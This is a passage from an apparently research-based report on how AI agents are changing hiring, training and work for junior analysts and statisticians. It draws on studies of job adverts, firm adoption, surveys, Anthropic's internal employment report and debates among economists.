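Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations barely changed the results either. However, the evidence against interest rates as an explanation is weaker than the table suggests. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office jobs.

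Adjusting for education makes the most difference. It halves the gap from 18 points to 9, which is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Pandemic disruption may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the adjusted figure is better. But AI may be especially good at what universities teach, and then adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range, and they do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

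Deming thinks remote work is a more likely cause than AI. Firms may be reluctant to hire beginners whom nobody will train in person. OPB reports that the New York Fed found fewer recent graduates going into jobs that can be done remotely, and Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in those occupations. Remote work has a smaller role in the ADP data. The two causes are hard to separate because many jobs exposed to AI, including most analysts' jobs, can be done from home.

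Firms may also be hiring fewer people in every occupation. CIO Dive reports an analysis by economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens of a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, in which companies keep their staff but recruit few people. That hurts first-time job seekers most, whatever their occupation. Rodgers and Kassens give AI only a narrow role.

### What each explanation predicts

If AI is the main cause, the gap should keep widening even after firms start hiring again, and it should reach workers in their late twenties. The gap at ages 26 to 30 is only about 5 points so far and could be due to chance. The losses should also be largest where employers use AI most. Young workers' employment in the most exposed group has fallen by about 19 per cent in the states with the heaviest use of Claude and by less in the states with the lightest use, though these states probably differ in other ways.

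If a general slowdown is holding back young analysts, as the Economic Policy Institute's comparison suggests, they should recover along with young electricians when hiring picks up. If remote work is the cause, young therapists and lawyers should struggle too, because they can often work from home, though their jobs have relatively little exposure to AI. Bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks allow the opposite test because their jobs are exposed to AI but hard to do remotely. The ADP records point to AI rather than remote work, because young workers' employment grew more slowly in exposed jobs even among those that people can't do from home.

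Danish records for 2025 and 2026 would be especially useful. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that firms reorganise tasks well before earnings or hours change, so workplaces that adopted AI early should eventually differ from the rest. If they still don't after several years of using agents, it will be hard to blame AI for the weak employment of young Danes. Edlich and Slok expect pay losses to spread as more firms adopt AI. The clearest sign of such losses among statisticians would be falling real pay for people who stay in the same job, because a change in who gets hired can't cause that.

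## Hiring by firms and the position of junior staff

Records sorted by occupation can show that employers took on fewer young analysts, but not whether those employers use AI. To find that out, researchers compare firms. Few firms publish how much AI they use, so researchers infer it from share prices, job adverts or employees' online CVs.

### The growth of agent use

AI companies measure use in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 models, handles about 2 per cent of the world's tokens. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, used OpenRouter's records to track the spread of AI agents. They count tokens as agent use when a model's response ends with a request to other software, for example to run code or open a file.

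| Month | All tokens (trillions) | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 21 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26 | 21.5% |
| March 2026 | 77 | 50.6% |
| June 2026 | 188 | 63.8% |
| September 2026 | 483 | 76.8% |

Agents used about 200 times as many tokens in September 2026 as a year earlier, but they didn't do 200 times as much work. In a sample of requests from June to October 2026, agent tasks averaged about 48,000 tokens per request and coding about 61,000, compared with 9,500 for everything else. On those averages, agent tasks and coding made up two-thirds of the tokens but about a quarter of the requests. Agents' share of spending has risen more slowly than their share of tokens because the price per token fell, according to a companion paper, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026).

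### Share prices and job adverts

Borri and colleagues then estimated how exposed each listed American company is to agents by looking at its share price. Suppose two retailers' shares usually rise and fall with the stock market. In weeks when agent use grows unusually fast, the first retailer's shares tend to do better than the market's movement would suggest, and the second's do not. The first retailer counts as more exposed. For each firm, the researchers estimate

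r = α + β × F + γ × m + error,

where r is the return on the firm's shares in a given week, F is that week's growth in agent tokens, and m is the return on the whole market. The firm's exposure is β. They estimate it from 26 weeks of data at a time and put all firms on a common scale, measured in standard deviations. If exposure follows a bell curve, a firm one standard deviation above the average is more exposed than about five firms in six.

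This exposure differs from task-based exposure. A company whose shares fall when agent use surges counts as having low exposure, even if agents threaten its business. High exposure therefore probably means that investors expect the company to gain from agents, perhaps by doing the same work with fewer people. There is some evidence that the measure captures real use of AI. Firms one standard deviation more exposed were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings over the following six months. On average, only 5.5 per cent of firms did so.

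Borri and colleagues matched these exposures to 34.8 million job adverts from 1,784 companies. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with 2.11 per cent lower growth in adverts over the next six months and 3.20 per cent lower growth over the next nine.

They also looked at the period after 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, which could work on its own for longer. They fixed each firm's exposure just before the release, so that later share prices couldn't affect it. Exposure was not significantly related to growth in adverts in the months before the release. Over the six months after it, firms with one standard deviation more exposure had 4.73 per cent lower growth in adverts. The estimate falls to 4.15 per cent after adjusting for exposure to AI use in general. For an average firm, which would otherwise post about 2,000 adverts in six months, the adjusted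 estimate means 82 fewer.

The next table divides the adverts by type, using the same adjustment.

| Type of advert | Difference in growth over six months |
|---|---|
| Senior job titles | −0.4% (could be chance) |
| All other job titles | −4.5% |
| Six or more years' experience | +1.5% (could be chance) |
| Up to five years' experience | −4.9% |
| Up to one year's experience | −3.3% |
| Two or more years' experience | −3.5% |
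| Applicant expected to use AI tools | −0.2% (could be chance) |
| No mention of AI tools | −5.2% |

The fall is in non-senior jobs, including those above entry level. Adverts asking for at least two years' experience fell about as much as those asking for one year or less. A hospital statistician with four years' experience, for example, would be in the affected group.

Average advertised pay did not fall at the more exposed firms. This is only mildly reassuring for junior analysts, since average pay, like data scientists' median pay, can rise simply because junior jobs disappear.

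Borri and colleagues took three occupation-based scores of AI exposure, from Eloundou and colleagues, Webb, and Anthropic, and averaged each over a firm's job adverts. None of the three averages predicted growth in the firm's adverts over six or nine months, after adjustment for industry and firm characteristics. An analyst's prospects may therefore depend more on her employer than on how her occupation ranks for exposure.

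The pattern of falls in job adverts casts some doubt on the explanation that agents are replacing analysts. If they were, a firm's adverts for analysts should fall more than its adverts for drivers. The estimated falls were 2.3 per cent for management and professional jobs and 2.8 per cent for production and transport jobs, which agents can hardly do. Health companies showed a larger fall than the average firm, while technology and telecommunications companies showed almost none. Agents could still be the cause if adopting them makes managers cautious about all recruitment, but that is a different process from taking over tasks.

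Share prices also respond to much more than AI. A company's shares may rise because investors expect it to cut costs for some other reason, and the rise may happen to fall in the same weeks as a rise in agent use. Such coincidences could easily occur in 26 weeks of returns. Comparing adverts for the same occupation at different firms still gives a fall of 3.28 per cent, so differences in the kinds of staff that firms recruit do not explain the result. However, exposure accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in advert growth between firms after the release.

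A firm can post fewer job adverts without cutting jobs if fewer of its employees resign. The sample also includes only listed companies, so it leaves out government agencies, universities and non-profit hospitals, where many statisticians work.

### Firms that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, counted employees instead of job adverts, using LinkedIn CVs covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They classed a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone who would build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up under 4 per cent of firms but about 16 per cent of employment.

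From 2015 until early 2023, junior employment followed parallel trends at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. It then fell at adopters, and six quarters later it was about 9 per cent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters. The fall in junior employment came mostly from reduced hiring, while juniors already at these firms became less likely to leave. Junior employment fell more among graduates of mid-ranking universities than among those from the most or least prestigious ones.

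Adopters are larger than other firms and may have had other problems. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore compared juniors with seniors within the same firm, which controls for anything that affects both groups equally. They again found a gap of about 9 per cent. They also found that tasks exposed to AI disappeared disproportionately from adopters' adverts for junior jobs, which is more direct evidence of automation than the share-price study provides.

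The timing of the fall is hard to explain by AI use alone, though, because early 2023 was only months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have handed much junior work to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut recruitment because they expected AI to do the work soon. If those firms overestimated AI, the fall may be temporary. The study's method also misses firms whose employees use AI without any official project, and it can't show how many junior jobs the whole economy has lost.

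A firm that uses AI to automate some tasks need not employ fewer people overall. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that firms needed less labour for tasks exposed to AI, but that firms that adopted it became more productive and grew, so the overall effect on employment was modest. Workers also did better when their exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. A statistician who no longer has to code, for example, can spend that time on study design, but she has no obvious task to switch to if AI takes over part of everything she does. The study covers 2010 to 2023, so its results mostly concern older kinds of AI.

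Investors seem to have expected gains from generative AI early on. After ChatGPT's release, firms with more exposed workforces gained about 5 per cent in value relative to less exposed firms. Eisfeldt and colleagues studied this rise and, according to Borri and colleagues, also found that the more exposed firms cut job adverts for exposed occupations. AI can therefore benefit shareholders while hurting applicants for analyst jobs.

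### Experienced staff in France

In November 2026 the French newspaper Les Echos reported that AI was now affecting experienced staff too. The article describes falling recruitment and few redundancies, a finding it attributes to the economists Aurélien Duthoit, of the credit insurer Coface, and Axelle Arquié, of a research project on threatened and emerging jobs. The headline of a Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *Будто страна в рецессии* (2026), makes the stronger claim that AI has displaced experienced specialists.

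*AI and employment* (Gibson, 2026) gives more figures from the study, in which Duthoit and Arquié compared occupations within the same sector using vacancies registered with France Travail, the public employment service. By the third quarter of 2026, an occupation with 10 percentage points more exposure to AI had 12.4 per cent lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's release. The figures for Germany and Sweden were 10.8 and 10.2 per cent. This relation was absent before the release and first appeared in the third quarter of 2023.

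The French falls by experience required were:

| Experience required | Fall in vacancies |
|---|---|
| Less than one year | 14% |
| One to two years | 19.4% |
| Two to four years | 14.1% |
| More than four years | 16% |

The differences between these groups could be due to chance. Duthoit says the results do not isolate AI's contribution, so the newspaper's comparison with a world "without ChatGPT" goes further than the evidence.

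These figures seem to contradict the American finding that senior jobs are holding up, but much of the conflict may come from how the studies define seniority. The top French group starts at four years' experience, while Borri and colleagues set the threshold at six. A post for a statistician with five years' experience would be in the most experienced group in the French study but the less experienced group in the American one. Both studies found falls among people with a few years' experience, but the French figures don't show people with ten or twenty years separately.

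Senior vacancies can also fall at once while senior employment hardly changes, for example when a firm keeps its senior statisticians but doesn't replace one who retires. Hosseini and Lichtinger's data also end in early 2025, before agents became common. The French study is a good reason to doubt that only beginners are affected, but it isn't strong evidence that seniors have lost their advantage.

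Other European evidence suggests a greater effect on young workers. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but that fewer contracts ended too. It also reports that total employment at heavy users of AI did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. The research covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The Danish workplace data, which showed no extra loss of young workers where employers encouraged chatbot use, are also evidence against large effects at individual firms.

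A study of 75 million job adverts from Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg found no decline in occupations exposed to AI. But the study, summarised in LISER's *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026), covers only 2018 to 2023, so it would have captured just the first months of the decline in France. Brookings considers claims about harm to particular groups of workers premature.

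### Who trains the next seniors

Even a modest fall in junior hiring could matter later, because many professionals learn judgement by doing simple work. A hospital trainee who cleans appointment records finds out how unreliable they can be, and ten years later she knows what to ask before she designs a study. If an AI agent cleans the records, the hospital gets them sooner, but the trainee misses that lesson.

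The economist Gary Becker argued that firms won't pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the employee once she has them. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that employers got around this by giving juniors work that earned the firm money while they learned. A law firm, for instance, could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's review of contracts. Luis Rayo, an economist quoted by Kellogg Insight (2026), describes the bargain from the employer's side: "I'm going to pay you less than how much you produce."

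Suppose, using invented figures, that a consulting firm pays a graduate $70,000 a year to clean data and write code, for which clients pay $90,000. The firm makes money while she learns. If an AI agent can do the same work for $5,000, clients will no longer pay $90,000 for it, and her training becomes an expense. The firm recovers that expense only if she stays, and a rival that trained nobody can afford to offer her more. Each firm does best by hiring experienced people trained elsewhere, but if every firm does this, there will eventually be too few of them.

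According to *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025), whether the bargain survives depends on the expertise leverage ratio. A later version of the paper defines this as the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI.

A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Let X be a trained person's yearly output and r the yearly rate at which she discounts future income. During training, the employer keeps everything she produces. She can leave at any time and earn what her current knowledge is worth, so the employer has to teach her gradually. With t years of training left, she will stay only if her current output is no more than X × e^(−rt). If training lasts T years in total, the employer's income from it is worth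 X × T × e^(−rT) at the start, which is greatest when T = 1/r. At that length, her output on the first day is X/e, or 37 per cent of a trained person's.

The employer therefore gives away the first 37 per cent and sells her the rest in return for cheap labour. This bargain survives if AI can do only the part that the employer gives away, but if AI can do more, the employer has less to sell and training gets shorter. With a ratio of 2, training lasts ln 2, or 69 per cent, of its former length. As the ratio approaches 1, its length approaches zero, and Garicano and Rayo warn that apprenticeships could collapse.

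AI affects both halves of the ratio. It raises the level a novice has to reach, but it may also make a trained statistician much more productive. If a senior can use agents to run five studies at once, training novices to that level may remain worthwhile even though agents do all the data cleaning. The ratio is hard to measure for statisticians because much of a senior's value lies in preventing bad studies, which isn't billed.

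One reply is that employers should redesign entry-level jobs instead of abolishing them. The University of Bath's *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job* urges managers to keep delegating to juniors even when AI would be quicker. This would preserve the training, but each firm would pay for it while its rivals also benefited. Firms would find it easier if trainees accepted lower pay or governments subsidised their training. Trainees can rarely borrow against skills they haven't yet acquired, so cutting their pay would favour those with family money.

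Some employers already offer more demanding first jobs. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports that "seniorised" entry-level roles in exposed French jobs have grown by 35 per cent since 2019, while other entry-level roles have declined. PwC sells advice to companies on such changes, and its comparison starts well before ChatGPT, so some of the growth may have other causes. These roles mainly help graduates who already have some judgement. Universities could teach more of it, but a course can't easily reproduce the experience of working for a manager who leaves out an important fact.

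Keeping junior posts is not enough if juniors pass their work to an agent, because engineers who let AI do their coding learned less in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. A trainee would need time to attempt some analyses herself and compare them with the agent's, so the firm would lose part of the saving from using the agent.

A shortage of senior staff might correct itself if their pay rose enough to make training juniors attractive again, but training takes years, and higher pay would increase the risk of poaching. AI agents might also take over senior work before the shortage arrives. A hospital with a single statistician has probably always relied on other employers to train her. It may not discover that they have stopped training juniors until it has to replace her.

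## Surveys and workplace reports on how analysts' work is changing

Hiring data can show that a hospital has stopped advertising for junior statisticians, but not what its remaining statistician now does. To find that out, researchers have to ask analysts or their employers. Most respondents were volunteers, and some of the employers sell AI, so their answers are better evidence of what kinds of change occur than of how common each one is.

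### Use of AI and worry about it

The table covers three groups of analysts. The figures for social scientists come from Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). Those for policy researchers come from a survey by the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), published in *2026 AI Survey Results* (2026), with further detail in PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026). The Market Research Institute International (MRII, 2026), a non-profit that trains market researchers, surveyed the third group.

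| | Social scientists | Policy researchers | Market researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,260 | 322 | 498 |
| Dates | Late February and March 2026 | 29 April to 20 May 2026 | Results published 28 April 2026 |
| Who could answer | Quantitative researchers invited to join a study that offered access to Claude | APPAM members and non-members, through email, a newsletter and social media | Market research professionals worldwide |
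| Any use of AI | 81% had tried it for research | 84% had used a general assistant in the past year | About half used it regularly |
| Deeper use | 20% used a coding agent more than once a week | 29% had used AI coding tools | About 10% had it fully built into standard work |

In early 2026, most analysts in these groups had tried AI, but few regularly used agents at work. More probably do now, since agent use grew severalfold between March and September.

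The 20 per cent figure may have been too high for social scientists in general, because an offer of access to Claude attracts people curious about AI. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* counted scientists whose public code shows use of Claude Code, and found no more than 3.4 per cent in any field. That count misses everyone who keeps their code private or uses another agent, so the true share in early 2026 was probably between the two figures.

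Use also varied widely. In Anthropic's survey, 39 per cent of economists used coding agents, but only 6 per cent of public health researchers did. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers used them, more than twice the share of tenured professors. Researchers with typically male names used agents at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names, and the gap remained among researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage. Junior researchers are therefore more likely than tenured professors to use the tools that seem to threaten junior jobs, and this might protect some of them.

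Policy researchers' most common concern was accuracy or reliability, which 80 per cent cited as a barrier to using AI more. About 60 per cent cited privacy. Yet 80 per cent had taught themselves to use the tools, only 16 per cent had received training from an employer or university, and about one in five felt very confident. Thirty-eight per cent said their institution had no formal rules on AI, which leaves them to decide for themselves how much of an agent's analysis to check.

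MRII found that 63 per cent of market researchers were concerned about losing work to AI, a sharp increase on earlier surveys, but 58 per cent expected their function to become more important. MRII's director presents this as a sign of confidence, but respondents may instead expect companies to rely more on market research and employ fewer people to do it.

Investment staff distinguished more sharply between jobs in a poll by the Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), a trade body for hedge funds and similar firms. Toulon reports the results in *Portfolio managers are safe from AI. Analysts are not*. Seventy-four per cent of respondents thought portfolio managers, who decide what to buy, would be the least affected by generative AI, and none thought they would be the most affected. Respondents ranked administrative staff as the most exposed, with investment analysts close behind.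 Toulon doesn't say how many people were polled or when, so the percentages deserve little weight.

The poll also measures opinion about who is safe, and that opinion could be wrong. Toulon points out that JPMorgan has built AI agents that beat a standard mix of shares and bonds when tested on past data. Toulon also quotes Jeremy Leung, an AI solutions manager at T. Rowe Price who used to manage portfolios at UBS. Leung expects the analyst's job to split between fewer, very productive analysts and a more standardised research operation that works through software, a prediction the poll can't test.

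A broader group of workers had similar expectations. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) described interviews that an AI system conducted with 1,250 professionals. According to Aigazine, 86 per cent of the general workforce group said AI saved them time, 55 per cent felt anxious about AI, and 48 per cent expected their job to shift towards supervising it. They described 65 per cent of their use as augmentation. By mid-2026, about half of the conversations in Claude's chat application looked like delegation, so people may hand over more work than they realise or want to admit.

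### Federal cuts as a separate cause of insecurity

Analysts can fear for their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. The American Statistical Association's *2026 Work and Salary Survey* (2026) ran from 26 January to 22 February. The association emailed 9,962 members, leaving out students and members in developing countries, and 1,445 (14.5 per cent) took part. More than half of the respondents worked in universities. The association describes the results as indicative and does not claim they represent all its members.

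The share who were very satisfied with their job security had fallen in every sector since 2020.

| Employer | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 84% | 13% |
| Nonprofits | 67% | 43% |
| For-profit businesses | 64% | 40% |
| Universities | 63% | 56% |

The federal figure for 2026 is based on only about 90 people, judging by the published percentages, but a fall of 71 points is far too large to be due to chance. The survey also gives cuts to federal spending and staff as a cause. Among federal employees, 55 per cent feared losing their job or being sent home without pay within a year because of the cuts, as did 46 per cent of those at nonprofits and 21 per cent at businesses.

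AI is unlikely to explain the steep fall in federal statisticians' satisfaction with job security, because they reported less effect from AI than any other group. Forty per cent said generative AI had affected their work at least somewhat, compared with 67 per cent in universities, where satisfaction with job security fell least. The cause of the 24-point drop at businesses is less clear. Some of those firms depend on federal contracts or data, but AI, higher interest rates and slower hiring could also have contributed.

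Eighty-five per cent of the statisticians surveyed would still encourage a young person to enter statistics or data science, down from 92 per cent in 2020, and only 1 per cent would discourage it. Many of those giving this advice have had long careers and did not have to find a first job in 2026.

### Inside Anthropic and its customers

The most detailed account of a single employer is Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It used employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). Anthropic sells the AI agents discussed in the study and was expected to list on the stock market soon after the report. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarises a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the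 motives behind the report and its framing.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic报告* (2026), junior staff made up 27 per cent of the company's new technical hires in early 2025 and 9 per cent in 2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 per cent. The company tripled in size within a year, while technical staff went from 61 to 56 per cent of all employees. If these changes cover roughly the same period, the number of technical staff grew to about 2.75 times its earlier level (3 × 56/61), and the number of junior technical staff grew by more than 80 per cent (2.75 × 14/21 = 1.84). If the number of technical staff hadn't changed, the fall in the junior share would have meant a third fewer juniors.

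The report also includes managers' own explanations, which hiring records lack. In April 2026, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Managers can misjudge their own reasons, and staff at an AI company may be especially ready to credit AI. Their answers are still more direct evidence than a correlation between share prices and job adverts.

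By August, the agents that employees directed had logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. This ratio is a poor measure of output, because three agents running for an hour count as three hours, however useful their results. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer notes that the agents spent more time waiting for people than working, and that the report never discusses whether keeping them busy matters to the business.

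Measures of output have a similar weakness. Engineers saved about five times as many code changes as in December 2025. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), describes a comparison between 192 engineers who had adopted agents and 74 who had not. Adopters added much more code afterwards, and colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than human-written code. But the engineers chose when to adopt agents, perhaps at the start of a project that needed a lot of code anyway. Anthropic acknowledges that more code doesn't necessarily mean better code or business results.

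Social scientists show the same gap between early output and finished work. In Anthropic's survey, those who used coding agents had posted about 75 per cent more working papers over six months than others in the same discipline and career stage, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. The submissions may come later, since journal articles take a long time to finish, or agents may help more with starting a project than with getting it through review. The users may also have been more productive to begin with, and Anthropic is running a randomised experiment to find out.

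Anthropic's *Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), which shares its title with Microsoft's study, draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, which matches the payroll records. They said that the most valuable uses of AI often required reorganising jobs around it. The headline of Cawley (2026), *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, comes from one account of how this was done, by moving people towards tasks that AI can't yet do. Staff can also feel watched when managers push them to use AI. The companies were paying customers that agreed to be interviewed, so the sample probably leaves out firms that tried AI and gave up.

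### Ten economists and an AI system

In the Axios article *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026), Jason Furman discussed a website of economic analysis he had built with AI. He said that, given a choice between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would regretfully choose the AI. The article started an argument in which Furman later estimated that about ten people with AI could do most of what the 35-person Council of Economic Advisers did.

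In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) compares two jobs he held at the Council of Economic Advisers. As a junior economist under President Clinton, he tracked data, wrote short memos and helped with speeches. He thinks AI could do 95 per cent of that job under the direction of senior people. As chair under President Obama, he spent most of his time in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress, which he says AI can't do.

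Furman attributes the difference to people's tasks, not their seniority or talent. He considers some of the council's economists with decades of experience exposed too, because they also spend most of their time analysing data and emailing the results to others. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body that hires similar people, are probably safer because they run meetings and build coalitions. Both groups would get the same exposure score if they were rated simply as "economists".

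Some former colleagues objected, for different reasons. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden. Bernstein says busy officials want to know how a jobs report fits the president's agenda and that day's trip, which takes an ability to read the room. Claudia Sahm, who once worked for Furman, replied that his junior staff went on to run research centres and serve in later administrations.

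Sahm's stronger argument, as reported in 凤凰网's *用AI换掉20个经济学家"引论战* (2026), is that the council's most important job is to stop bad ideas, which AI models tend not to point out. Economists on loan from universities or the Federal Reserve have less to lose by saying no to a president. Junior staff, who haven't yet absorbed every doctrine of the field, are often the first to look puzzled. She recalls the president asking why nearly half of Americans still couldn't find $400 in an emergency, seven years into a recovery. She says AI would have sped up the data work but couldn't have found the answer, because nobody had it.

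Furman's estimate covers the reports and memos the council used to produce, while Sahm is defending the council's ability to notice what nobody had asked about, so both could be right. A hospital that replaced its junior statisticians with agents might still get all its usual reports but never learn about a bad scheme that a puzzled trainee would have stopped. Furman's own test also gives some reason for caution. EconoTimes reports that a system he built wrote a 65-page economics paper in about six hours from a short prompt, and that he judged it below the standard of a mid-level journal. His figure of ten is one experienced person's judgement, and he did not offer it as a staffing plan.

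### Federal statistical agencies

Government statisticians have moved more slowly, and their reports describe specific tasks more than whole jobs. *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI* (Gerard, 2026) covers a meeting where agencies compared their experience.

The clearest case is at the Census Bureau, which turns people's descriptions of their work into standard industry and occupation codes. In 2012, software coded about 30 per cent of cases and clerks coded the rest. With language models, the bureau now sends about 500,000 fewer cases a year to clerks. Lynda Laughlin, who heads the branch responsible, said that staff still have to find out where the errors concentrate and how they affect the published figures. A model that is 95 per cent accurate overall might fail mostly on new kinds of job, for example, which would distort the trends that users want to see.

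This automated clerical work and gave statisticians more checking to do. The change fits the exposure scores, which rank statistical assistants above statisticians. It does not show how many clerks lost their jobs, because the bureau could have moved them to other work.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that AI had saved nearly 41,460 staff hours and redirected them to more valuable work. That is a year's work for about 20 full-time employees, at about 2,080 hours each. Such totals depend on how long someone thinks the work would have taken without AI, and they do not measure the value of what people did instead.

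Agencies also face a limit that most companies don't, because they hold confidential records on people and firms, and AI models can retain information from their training data. An AI agent that works well on public data may therefore be of little use for most of a federal statistician's work.

### Five ways of adapting

Analysts and their employers describe several of the same responses, though some have happened and others are only proposals.

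The best-documented change is a move from producing analyses to specifying and checking them. At Anthropic, the time employees spent managing agents rose from 10 to 22 per cent of their work, according to the company's own analysis of chat summaries. In its April 2026 survey, 20 per cent of staff said their job had changed from doing tasks to managing several Claudes, which one engineer compared to minding children. This change has been observed, but at a company that is far from typical. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so a statistician who supervised several agents would have to choose what to check and could miss a silent failure in the rest.

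Analysts' move closer to decision-making is still mostly a plan. Pam Forbus, who runs market research at the food company Mondelez and sits on MRII's board, wants research teams to shape decisions and strategy because AI will answer routine questions. David Matteson of the National Institute of Statistical Sciences told the federal meeting that statisticians should be partners from the start, not reviewers asked to "bless the system" afterwards. Leading statisticians make similar arguments. Some changes at Anthropic are consistent with this shift. Hiring managers now give more weight to judgement and autonomy, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that the median employee spends 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year ago. But a hospital, for example, makes a limited number of decisions, so it can't involve every analyst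 in making them.

Some analysts build tools for other people. Casey Mulligan, now chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, built AI tools in two federal offices. He says that demand for economists then increased, but he is describing his own project. If staffing records supported his claim, this would be a real case of elastic demand for analysis.

AI also lets people take on neighbouring roles. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025) describes engineers who had begun doing database or user interface work they would once have been afraid to attempt. By their own estimate, 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. Some worried about losing skills they had worked hard to acquire.

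This adaptation can come at an analyst's expense. 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) describes an Anthropic salesperson who built a data dashboard in three or four hours, which had previously been far beyond him. He knew which customer information belonged together, so he may have made a more useful dashboard than an analyst would have. AI let him take on work from a neighbouring role, but it also gave the company one less reason to employ an analyst who mainly builds sales dashboards.

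The last response is to leave. In the statisticians' survey, 23 per cent of respondents had looked seriously for a new job in the past year. This figure measures job searches, not departures, and the survey doesn't connect them with AI. Federal cuts could explain many of these searches, and some people look for a new job in any year.

### Who could move to other work

Whether analysts can realistically leave depends on what other jobs they could do. Furman's two White House councils, for example, hire similar people for work that AI affects very differently. A junior economist at one could probably do the job at the other with little retraining. A hospital statistician who already persuades clinics to join studies might similarly move into managing trials. Someone who has only written code from other people's specifications has fewer such options.

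The evidence from employment records is mixed. Danish chatbot users who changed occupation did well, but most of them probably chose to move, and people who choose to move usually have a better job to go to. Americans from occupations exposed to AI have been taking longer to find new work, even those with stable work histories. Good qualifications may therefore not protect an analyst much if the other jobs she would apply for are also exposed.

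An employer can make moving easier by finding people another post before their work disappears. Anthropic has begun to set up an early-warning system and a way of redeploying staff internally, but it concedes in its report that companies can't solve the shortage of entry-level jobs this way. Graduates who never got a first job have no employer to redeploy them. Redeployment is easier at a firm that is tripling in size and has plenty of vacancies than at a statistical agency under a hiring freeze, which has few.

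Training might give analysts more choice, but MRII found that market researchers' motivation to take courses had fallen over the past year, even as employers expected more new skills from them. MRII sells such courses, so it has a commercial interest in demand for them. Market researchers may doubt that a course chosen in 2026 will still be useful when they need it.

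## Research on threats to professional identity

An analyst may feel a loss when AI takes over work she was proud of. Researchers have mostly studied this and other threats to professional identity by interviewing people whose work had recently changed. They interviewed few statisticians, so most of the evidence comes from data scientists, software engineers and other professionals.

### Threats and responses

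Much of this research builds on the theory in *UNDER THREAT* (Petriglieri, 2011), which defines an identity threat as an experience that a person interprets as potential harm to the value, meanings or enactment of an identity. Suppose a hospital gives its statistician an AI agent that fits all her models. If managers start to treat a model as something anyone can order, being a statistician has lost value. If she is no longer sure what a statistician is for, the meaning of the identity has changed. And if she still believes that statisticians build models but never gets to build one, she can't enact the identity.

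These harms can occur separately. IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, points out that the meaning of people's work may change while they feel as valued as before. Much also depends on the person, and a colleague who never liked modelling might welcome the same agent.

Petriglieri describes six responses, three that protect the identity and three that change it.

| Aim | Response | What the statistician might do |
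|---|---|---|
| Protect the identity | Derogation | Tell colleagues that the agent's models are worthless |
| | Concealment | Avoid mentioning that she is a statistician |
| | Positive distinctiveness | Show managers an error that only a statistician would have caught |
| Change the identity | Meaning change | Decide that a statistician is really someone who designs studies |
| | Importance change | Care less about her profession and more about her family |
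| | Exit | Leave the profession |

Petriglieri expected derogation and concealment to leave the threat in place, because they change neither the identity nor anyone's opinion of it. *Exploring the social identity threat response framework* (Holmes, Whitman and colleagues, 2016) compared the theory with 84 stories by American business students and professionals about threats to their own identities. Only 28 stories fitted any of the theory's six responses. The writers protected the identity in 25 of these and changed it in three. Many of the other writers did something constructive about the problem (24 stories), ignored it (14) or asked for help (5). The threat ended in six of the seven stories involving derogation, a better result than the theory predicts.

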